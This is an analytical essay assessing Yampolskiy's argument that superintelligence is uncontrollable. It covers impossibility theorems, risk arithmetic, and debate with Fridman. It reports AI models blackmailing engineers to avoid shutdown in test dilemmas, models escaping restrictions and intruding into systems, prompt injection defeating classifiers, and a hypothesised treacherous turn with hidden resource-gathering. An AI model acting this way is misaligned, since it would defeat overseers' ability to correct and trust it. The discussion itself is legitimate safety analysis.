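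The standard objection is that engineers don't need to check every possible program, only the one they have built. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Its behaviour is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Stuart Russell makes the same point in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. He says "we would be toast" if the task were to control a highly intelligent machine that might as well have arrived from outer space, but people get to design the machine.

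CSER also suggested that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That looks harder than it did in 2021, because AI agents now routinely write and run their own code. Developers could restrict which programs an agent may run, but Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a system limited enough to verify wouldn't help with problems like epidemics and poverty.

### A 9 percent chance of safety by design

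Yampolskiy accepts the objection in theory. His reply is that in practice the first AGI will probably be an arbitrary program anyway, because most of the people building AI are not trying to make it safe. He estimates the odds from conference attendance. A top machine learning conference draws about 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100, so safety researchers make up 1 percent of the field. He then generously assumes that each of them is ten times as productive as other researchers:

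(1 × 10) / (1 × 10 + 99) = 10/109 ≈ 9%

That leaves a 91 percent chance that nobody designed the first AGI for safety from the ground up.

The arithmetic is right, but the model behind it is poor. It treats AGI as a lottery in which every researcher holds tickets, whereas a few companies build the most capable systems and choose how much to spend on safety. The result also depends heavily on the inputs: if safety researchers made up 10 percent of the field, the same formula would give 53 percent. Because funding could change the result, it is not evidence that control is impossible.

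The reply also uses "arbitrary" in two senses. In Rice's theorem, it means that the checker must work for every possible program. A company that ignores safety still produces one particular program, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that program is easy or hard to check.

A better version of the reply would point out that Russell's optimism excluded any method of building AI that guarantees we won't understand the result, and that even safety-minded companies grow their networks instead of designing them in detail. If designing for safety from the ground up means writing a system that people can verify, then 9 percent may be too high, however many safety researchers there are. But the obstacle would then be how companies choose to build AI, which they could change, though they would have to give something up.

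### Newer proofs about alignment

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) has since used Rice's theorem to show that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI will always satisfy a "judge", a function that determines from an AI's input and output whether the output is acceptable. But the paper also shows that engineers can build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems from parts and operations that they have already proved safe.

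An ordinary neural network is a special case because it performs a fixed amount of computation and then stops. If its input is always L bits long, an auditor could in principle try all 2^L inputs and check every answer. The question is therefore decidable, but the check could not be finished in practice. A 100-character message, at eight bits per character, has 2^800 possible versions, or more than 10^240.

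Melo and colleagues prefer to run the judge alongside the network and replace any output it rejects with a harmless default. This works for any system that is certain to stop. An agent that calls a network repeatedly may never stop, so they would add a counter that forces it to. The journal version has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), but guaranteed halting only makes it possible in principle to check whether a machine is aligned. Writing the judge also requires a definition of harm, which nobody has.

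Several papers from late 2025 and 2026 add further limits:

- *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that for any checker there are truths it can't verify.
- *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy, once the cases are complex enough.
- *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives a precise meaning to Yampolskiy's term "unverifiability". Alignment is undecidable for a system that may face unlimited situations, and decidable but impractical to check for a fixed, finite one.
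- *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states its result in its title.

The word "every" in that last title matters because a verifier that can't certify every safe program will reject some safe ones, but it need not approve any unsafe ones. A building inspector who approves only the designs she can check will likewise reject some sound buildings without ever approving a bad one. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* describes a choice between a verifier that misses genuine guarantees and one that issues false certificates. Regulators should prefer the first kind. None of these theorems rules out a superintelligence that such a verifier would approve, though nobody has shown that one exists.

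*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), despite its title, grants that some restricted systems may be easy to verify and denies only that a general procedure could certify alignment in open-ended use. Its practical evidence is more worrying than its theorems. Developers who can't verify a system can monitor it instead, but the paper cites work by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian on prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The classifiers meant to detect these attacks did little better than chance when the attacks manipulated context.

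### Forty-four impossibility results

The survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy is the fullest collection of such results. Its table lists 44 from computer science, control theory, economics and ethics, grouped by cause. Some, such as Rice's theorem, limit what anyone can prove. Others limit what anyone can learn from data, or whether anyone can tell apart two explanations that fit the same observations. The rest concern problems that would take too long to compute, or goals that conflict.

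The list is less conclusive than it looks. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark several entries as unproven, including Yampolskiy's claim that advanced AI is unexplainable. They mark the uncontrollability of AI as proven, but not rigorously, and again only "under degenerate conditions". One entry, on "free lunches" in certain learning problems, describes something that is possible.

Many of the established theorems also have weaker implications for AI than they seem to. Under the good regulator theorem, the best and simplest controller of a system must contain a model of it. Yampolskiy infers that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one. But according to the survey, the theorem is about optimal control, and an adequate controller can do without a model. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without a model of the air in it. Likewise, Kenneth Arrow proved that no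 voting system can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, but countries still use voting systems that don't meet them all.

One LessWrong commenter objected that the average item on Yampolskiy's list has premises too strong to be very relevant to AI. Brcic and Yampolskiy partly agree, since they found some theorems too specific or dependent on hidden assumptions. They conclude that 100 percent guarantees are out of reach but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". They ask how high a probability would be enough but don't answer.

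In *Impossibility theorems in AI*, Brcic quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton's advice that someone who proves that no method of a certain type can solve a problem should look carefully at methods of other types. Lipton worries that people who write such proofs are often careless about which methods they have excluded.

### Narrow AI and a conditional pause

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy recommends building many powerful but narrow systems. Each would be easier to control than an AGI, and together they might do much of what an AGI would. People would still have at least one important job, general thinking. He also wants an "undo" button for whatever path humanity chooses, and would consider limited moratoriums and partial bans.

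Yampolskiy says narrow systems can be safe because they have a finite number of possible mistakes. That is true of tic-tac-toe, but a program that predicts protein structures is also a neural network that nobody fully understands. It is safer mainly because it only outputs structures. So Yampolskiy is willing to trust a system that nobody can fully explain, as long as its reach is limited. A collection of narrow systems that acts like an AGI would no longer be limited in that way, and people would have to control it. His own paper includes a list of reasons for pessimism from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of which is that building tools instead of agents doesn't look workable.

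He told Fridman that the only way to win the game of general superintelligence "is not to play it". He proposed a pause that would last until developers had specific safety capabilities, such as the tools for explanation, prediction and verification he had asked for, rather than until a fixed date. The pause becomes a permanent ban if he is right that control is impossible, but if he is wrong, developers will eventually meet the conditions and can go ahead.

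Whether developers could ever pass this test depends on the standard they must meet. If they must provide 100 percent guarantees, the pause is a permanent ban, because Yampolskiy and Brcic argue that nobody can ever provide them. If regulators would accept a very low probability of failure, the pause could end, but someone would have to decide how low and find a way to measure it.

Yampolskiy also doubted that governments could enforce such a pause. His paper *On Controllability of AI* quotes Dustin Juliano's argument that even if one group builds a safe AI, another can independently build an equally capable one with no safety features and distribute it so widely that nobody can recall it. A pause would likewise fail if a single capable developer ignored it.

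Self-interest might sustain a pause. Yampolskiy argues that nobody benefits from an uncontrolled AI, including the people who programmed it. He also quotes Paul Christiano, who thought that even a proof of impossibility would be useful, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI and a proof would make it easier to agree not to. But Yampolskiy's proof rules out only perfect control, so it gives a developer who would accept a small risk for an enormous gain no reason to stop.

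## From imperfect control to near-certain catastrophe

Even if control is never perfect, people might still control a superintelligence well enough to survive. Yampolskiy gets from imperfect control to near-certain doom with an argument about time and stakes, which he made in pieces during the interview:

1. Nobody can build a superintelligence without flaws, or keep it free of them while it learns and changes.
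2. It will operate for a century or more, which gives any flaw plenty of time to matter.
3. The damage a system can do grows with its capability, so a flaw in a superintelligence can harm everyone.
4. Humanity gets only one chance, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake.
5. Catastrophe is therefore nearly certain.

Fridman objected that getting a chatbot to do something unintended is a long way from killing billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that today's systems do little damage when they fail because they aren't capable of more, and that damage from a system able to affect all of humanity would be "proportionate". But a system's capability limits only how bad a failure can be, not how bad failures usually are. A modern airliner can kill far more people than a biplane could, yet its passengers are much safer. Airliners became safe because engineers learned from crashes, so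 the comparison applies to AI only if people can also learn from AI failures that don't kill everyone.

Yampolskiy partly allows for this. *On Controllability of AI* says that people get one chance at the hardest control problem but may get several at easier ones. The question then is whether lessons from weaker systems still hold for a superintelligence.

Yampolskiy calls a permanently controlled superintelligence a "perpetual safety machine". Physicists can reject any design for a perpetual motion machine without examining it, because it would violate the conservation of energy. Yampolskiy has no comparable law, since his proof rules out only perfect control. Control that can't last forever could also still last a long time. A battery-powered bell in an Oxford laboratory will eventually stop, but it has been ringing on the same batteries since 1840.

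### What a yearly risk adds up to

Yampolskiy has not proposed a yearly risk, so the rates below are illustrative. Each is the chance that an existing superintelligence causes a catastrophe in a given year if it hasn't already caused one.

| Yearly risk | Total over 100 years | Total over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7%, constant | 99.9% | effectively 100% |
| 1%, constant | 63% | over 99.99% |
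| 0.1%, constant | about 10% | 63% |
| 1% at first, halving every decade | about 18% | about 18% |
| 0.1% at first, doubling every decade | over 99.99% | effectively 100% |

If the yearly risk is a constant r, the total risk over 100 years is 1 − (1 − r)^100. For the total to reach 99.9 percent, r must be about one in fifteen. Any constant risk leads to near-certainty eventually, but at 0.1 percent a year, reaching 99.9 percent takes almost 7,000 years. The claim that nobody can control AI indefinitely is therefore very different from the claim that it will kill us this century.

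The last two rows show that whether the risk rises or falls can matter more than where it starts. If the risk halves every decade, the total never rises much above 18 percent. If it starts at a tenth of that level but doubles every decade, catastrophe is almost certain within the century. Yampolskiy expects something like the second pattern because he thinks people can keep up with AI "for a while", until the gap in intelligence becomes too wide.

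In his own paper, Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky on what an impossibility proof would have to show. One such proof would show that an AI can't modify itself many times while keeping its goals knowably stable and its cumulative chance of failure low. Proving that the chance of failure is never zero is a much weaker result.

Yampolskiy also based his argument on the number of decisions an AI system would make. A system that makes a billion decisions a second for a century makes about 3 × 10^18 of them. To keep the total risk below 1 percent, the average chance that a decision ends in disaster would have to be under about 3 in 10^21. But an error need not cause a disaster. Computer chips perform billions of operations a second, and their rare errors usually do no harm or get caught. If three independent checks each miss one error in a thousand, only one error in a billion gets past all three.

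The calculation fails if the system is trying to beat the checks. It would then search for a case that defeats all three, and Yampolskiy told Fridman that attackers "only need to find one exploit". So his argument from bugs also needs the premise that a superintelligence will at some point work against the people running it.

### Multiplying the stages

A near-certain catastrophe also requires every stage leading to it to be near-certain. For P(doom) to reach 99.9 percent, the chances that someone builds a superintelligence, that people lose control of it and that the loss is catastrophic must average above 99.96 percent, and none can be below 99.9 percent. Yampolskiy would have to put the combined chance of everything that could prevent superintelligence from being built, including the microchip catastrophe he himself suggested, below one in a thousand.

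The last stage is the hardest to defend as near-certain, because Yampolskiy has written that "loss of control to AI doesn't necessarily mean existential risk". In the same passage, he explains that loss of control means a superintelligence decides everything. If such a system spares humanity one time in ten, P(doom) in the sense of extinction can't exceed 90 percent.

Critics can get a low probability of doom by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. Suppose a critic gives 90 percent to someone building a superintelligence, 40 percent to ordinary training leaving it dangerous, 40 percent to better methods failing too, 50 percent to nobody shutting it down after a warning, and 80 percent to it being able to kill everyone. The product is about 6 percent.

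The usual reply is that the stages are not independent. If ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably hard, so better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising the last three figures to 80, 80 and 90 percent gives about 21 percent. A critic can also lower the result by splitting the scenario into more stages or leaving out other routes to disaster. Optimists can make a related mistake. Baumann, whom *On Controllability of AI* quotes as putting the chance of successful alignment at about 80 percent, argues that only one of many approaches has to work, but this is less reassuring if they would all fail for the same reason.

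The reply is a good reason to distrust very low estimates, but it doesn't justify 99.9 percent. The probability that all the stages happen can't exceed the probability of the least likely one, however closely they are connected.

### A decade of waiting

Yampolskiy does not expect a superintelligence to attack people right away. He told Fridman that it would be weak at first, so it might spend a decade gathering resources and making backups. This is the treacherous turn again, which he compared to a change in an employee's behavior after a promotion. An employee has good reasons to be honest and follow orders, but those reasons may disappear once the employee becomes the boss.

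A system doesn't have to plan the turn from the start. Yampolskiy also described people who grow up in religious families, read new books and leave the religion. A system that keeps learning could likewise lose goals it had really held.

Fridman answered that a takeover would require access to power grids, government and the economy, which bureaucracies would hand over slowly, perhaps over one or two decades. Yampolskiy said that software already runs nuclear plants and airlines. He argued that if AI gets better results, people will demand that it take over, and if they don't, it can hack or manipulate its way in. Their timetables are similar, but they disagree about whether anyone would notice the danger in that time.

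Waiting would be risky for the system too. Within ten years its developers might retrain it or build a stronger rival with different goals, so it might do better to act early even with poor odds. Weaker systems with similar goals might also try first and fail, which would warn people unless the first system with such goals was already good at hiding them.

### Whether warnings come in time

Fridman's main argument for optimism was that people respond to visible danger. He expected small but dramatic failures to come first, after which regulators would step in and engineers would start projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In June 2024 he said he had seen no example of an intelligent AI system causing significant damage.

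Yampolskiy thought the dangerous ability might appear partway through training. In his example, a company trains a model for nine months, starting at about human level. The model becomes superintelligent after two months, but nobody tests it until training ends. One remedy is to test during training, which companies have begun to do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family for which Anthropic ran a live alignment assessment during training, and that the assessment revealed several problems. Such testing makes Yampolskiy's scenario less likely, though a dangerous model might still pass a test it can recognise.

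He also argued that accidents "kind of serve like vaccines". If an AI accident kills 12 people, others will point out that smoking kills more and carry on, more confident that the danger is small. Fridman replied that it matters how people die. He said the public may accept crashes caused by automation if automation saves lives overall, but would react differently to an AI that murdered someone.

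Events in 2026 partly contradict the vaccine theory. According to *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, OpenAI's research models got around their restrictions in July and broke into part of another company's systems. In response, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of one kind on hold. After another model gained unauthorised internet access in September, the company paused training again and cancelled a release planned for October. In November, its chief scientist proposed that frontier companies adopt shared limits on capability until they can better understand and monitor their models.

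The incidents made a leading developer more cautious, as Fridman predicted, and the models acted before they were strong enough to get away with it. But nobody can count the systems that hide successfully, and a two-week pause falls far short of the Manhattan Project-style effort Fridman had in mind.

Warnings can also be ambiguous. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI could speed up AI research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This uncertainty is a problem for any plan to act once a threshold is reached. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found from METR's tests of public models that measurement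 is also getting harder.

The time available to react is also shrinking. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

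Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better AI systems, less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time between a warning at one level of capability and the danger at the next, even though it is not the overnight leap that Fridman doubted, from a system that helps write emails to one that destroys civilization.

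### Whether people can steer what they grow

Fridman also read out an argument by LeCun that people control AI's risks because they build it and have "agency in what it becomes". LeCun says that AI is not a natural phenomenon that just happens to them, and that open research and open-source software are the best ways to understand and reduce its risks.

Yampolskiy said he couldn't make a case that LeCun was right. He argued that people did design AI when they wrote its rules by hand, but that now they grow models. After training a model for six months, he said, they may need two or three years to discover even its basic abilities. When Fridman suggested that LeCun sees a ceiling on what such systems can do, Yampolskiy replied that any ceiling could be far above human ability. He agreed that open source has worked well for ordinary software, but compared releasing powerful agents to handing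 weapons to psychopaths.

People can shape what they grow without fully understanding it. Dog breeders, for example, bred gentle dogs for thousands of years without understanding genes. LeCun is right that AI developers likewise influence the result, since they choose the training data, what to reward and when to stop training. Whether they control the risks depends on how reliably the effects of those choices carry over to situations the training didn't cover.

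The evidence on that is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues studied models that, in fictional dilemmas, sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Teaching a model the reasons for behaving well worked better than only showing it the right behaviour. According to Huxiu, adding ethical reasons cut the rate of misbehaviour from 22 percent to 3 percent, while the conventional method cut it only to 15 percent. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, although neither resembled the test.

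In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible because some training methods generalize much better than others. But developers can't yet rely on training to generalize, and a superintelligence would meet situations much further from its training than a new set of fictional dilemmas.

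In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), had already judged most current models "pretty well aligned". He even thought it would be a close call whether to trust the considered wishes of an older model, Claude 3 Opus, or those of an average person. But he remained very worried about later models.

Finally, Yampolskiy is pessimistic because safety lags behind capability. He told Fridman that ten times the computing power reliably produces a better model, but ten times the money doesn't buy ten times the safety. He said he could name ten breakthrough papers in machine learning but would struggle to name equally important ones in safety, where researchers often solve a toy problem and identify ten new ones.

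That was a reasonable description when people did all the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods greatly reduced these problems, including on a test the AI had not used and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

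If computing power can produce safety research, safety need not fall steadily behind. But Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing tests can score. They left out tasks whose answers people can't easily judge, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. A treacherous turn poses that kind of problem. And a method that works on a model 4.7 times larger may still fail on a superintelligence.

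### The interview's predictions by December 2026

In June 2024, Yampolskiy said that prediction markets put AGI in 2026 and that he had heard the same from the heads of AI companies, though he didn't know for sure. 2026 looks too early by his own strict definition of AGI, which includes physical work. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found no large effects on GDP or employment so far.

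In other respects, progress was faster than almost anyone expected. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics around 2054. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

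People do not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year were mostly close. The median forecast for the top score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the actual figure was 40.7 percent. The main exception was a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. But Fridman's feeling in 2024 that AGI was "still far away" has held up less well than Yampolskiy's sense of urgency.

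The same is true of agency. Fridman said in 2024 that AI companies were building tools and that the current architecture didn't seem to support systems that make their own decisions and deceive people about them. When he said that GPT-4 lacked agency, Yampolskiy replied, "Not yet." Two years later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment" that would run without people's knowledge.

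Yampolskiy also said that developers might "do good job with GPT-5, six, seven". OpenAI has since reached GPT-6 without a catastrophe, though there have been incidents. Because he expected both early successes and accidents, neither is much evidence of whether control will eventually fail. Faster progress is mainly evidence about when a superintelligence might arrive. He told Fridman that if they disagreed only about whether his predictions would take years or decades, he could accept decades.

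Evidence about whether the yearly risk is rising or falling is more useful. Yampolskiy's case would be weaker if serious incidents became rarer as models grew more capable and people gave them more freedom, and if safety methods developed on weak models kept working on much stronger ones. His case would be stronger if each generation needed new fixes, or if companies stopped pausing after incidents. A few years of such evidence could make a constant or rising risk more or less plausible, but it could not support a figure as precise as 99.9 percent.
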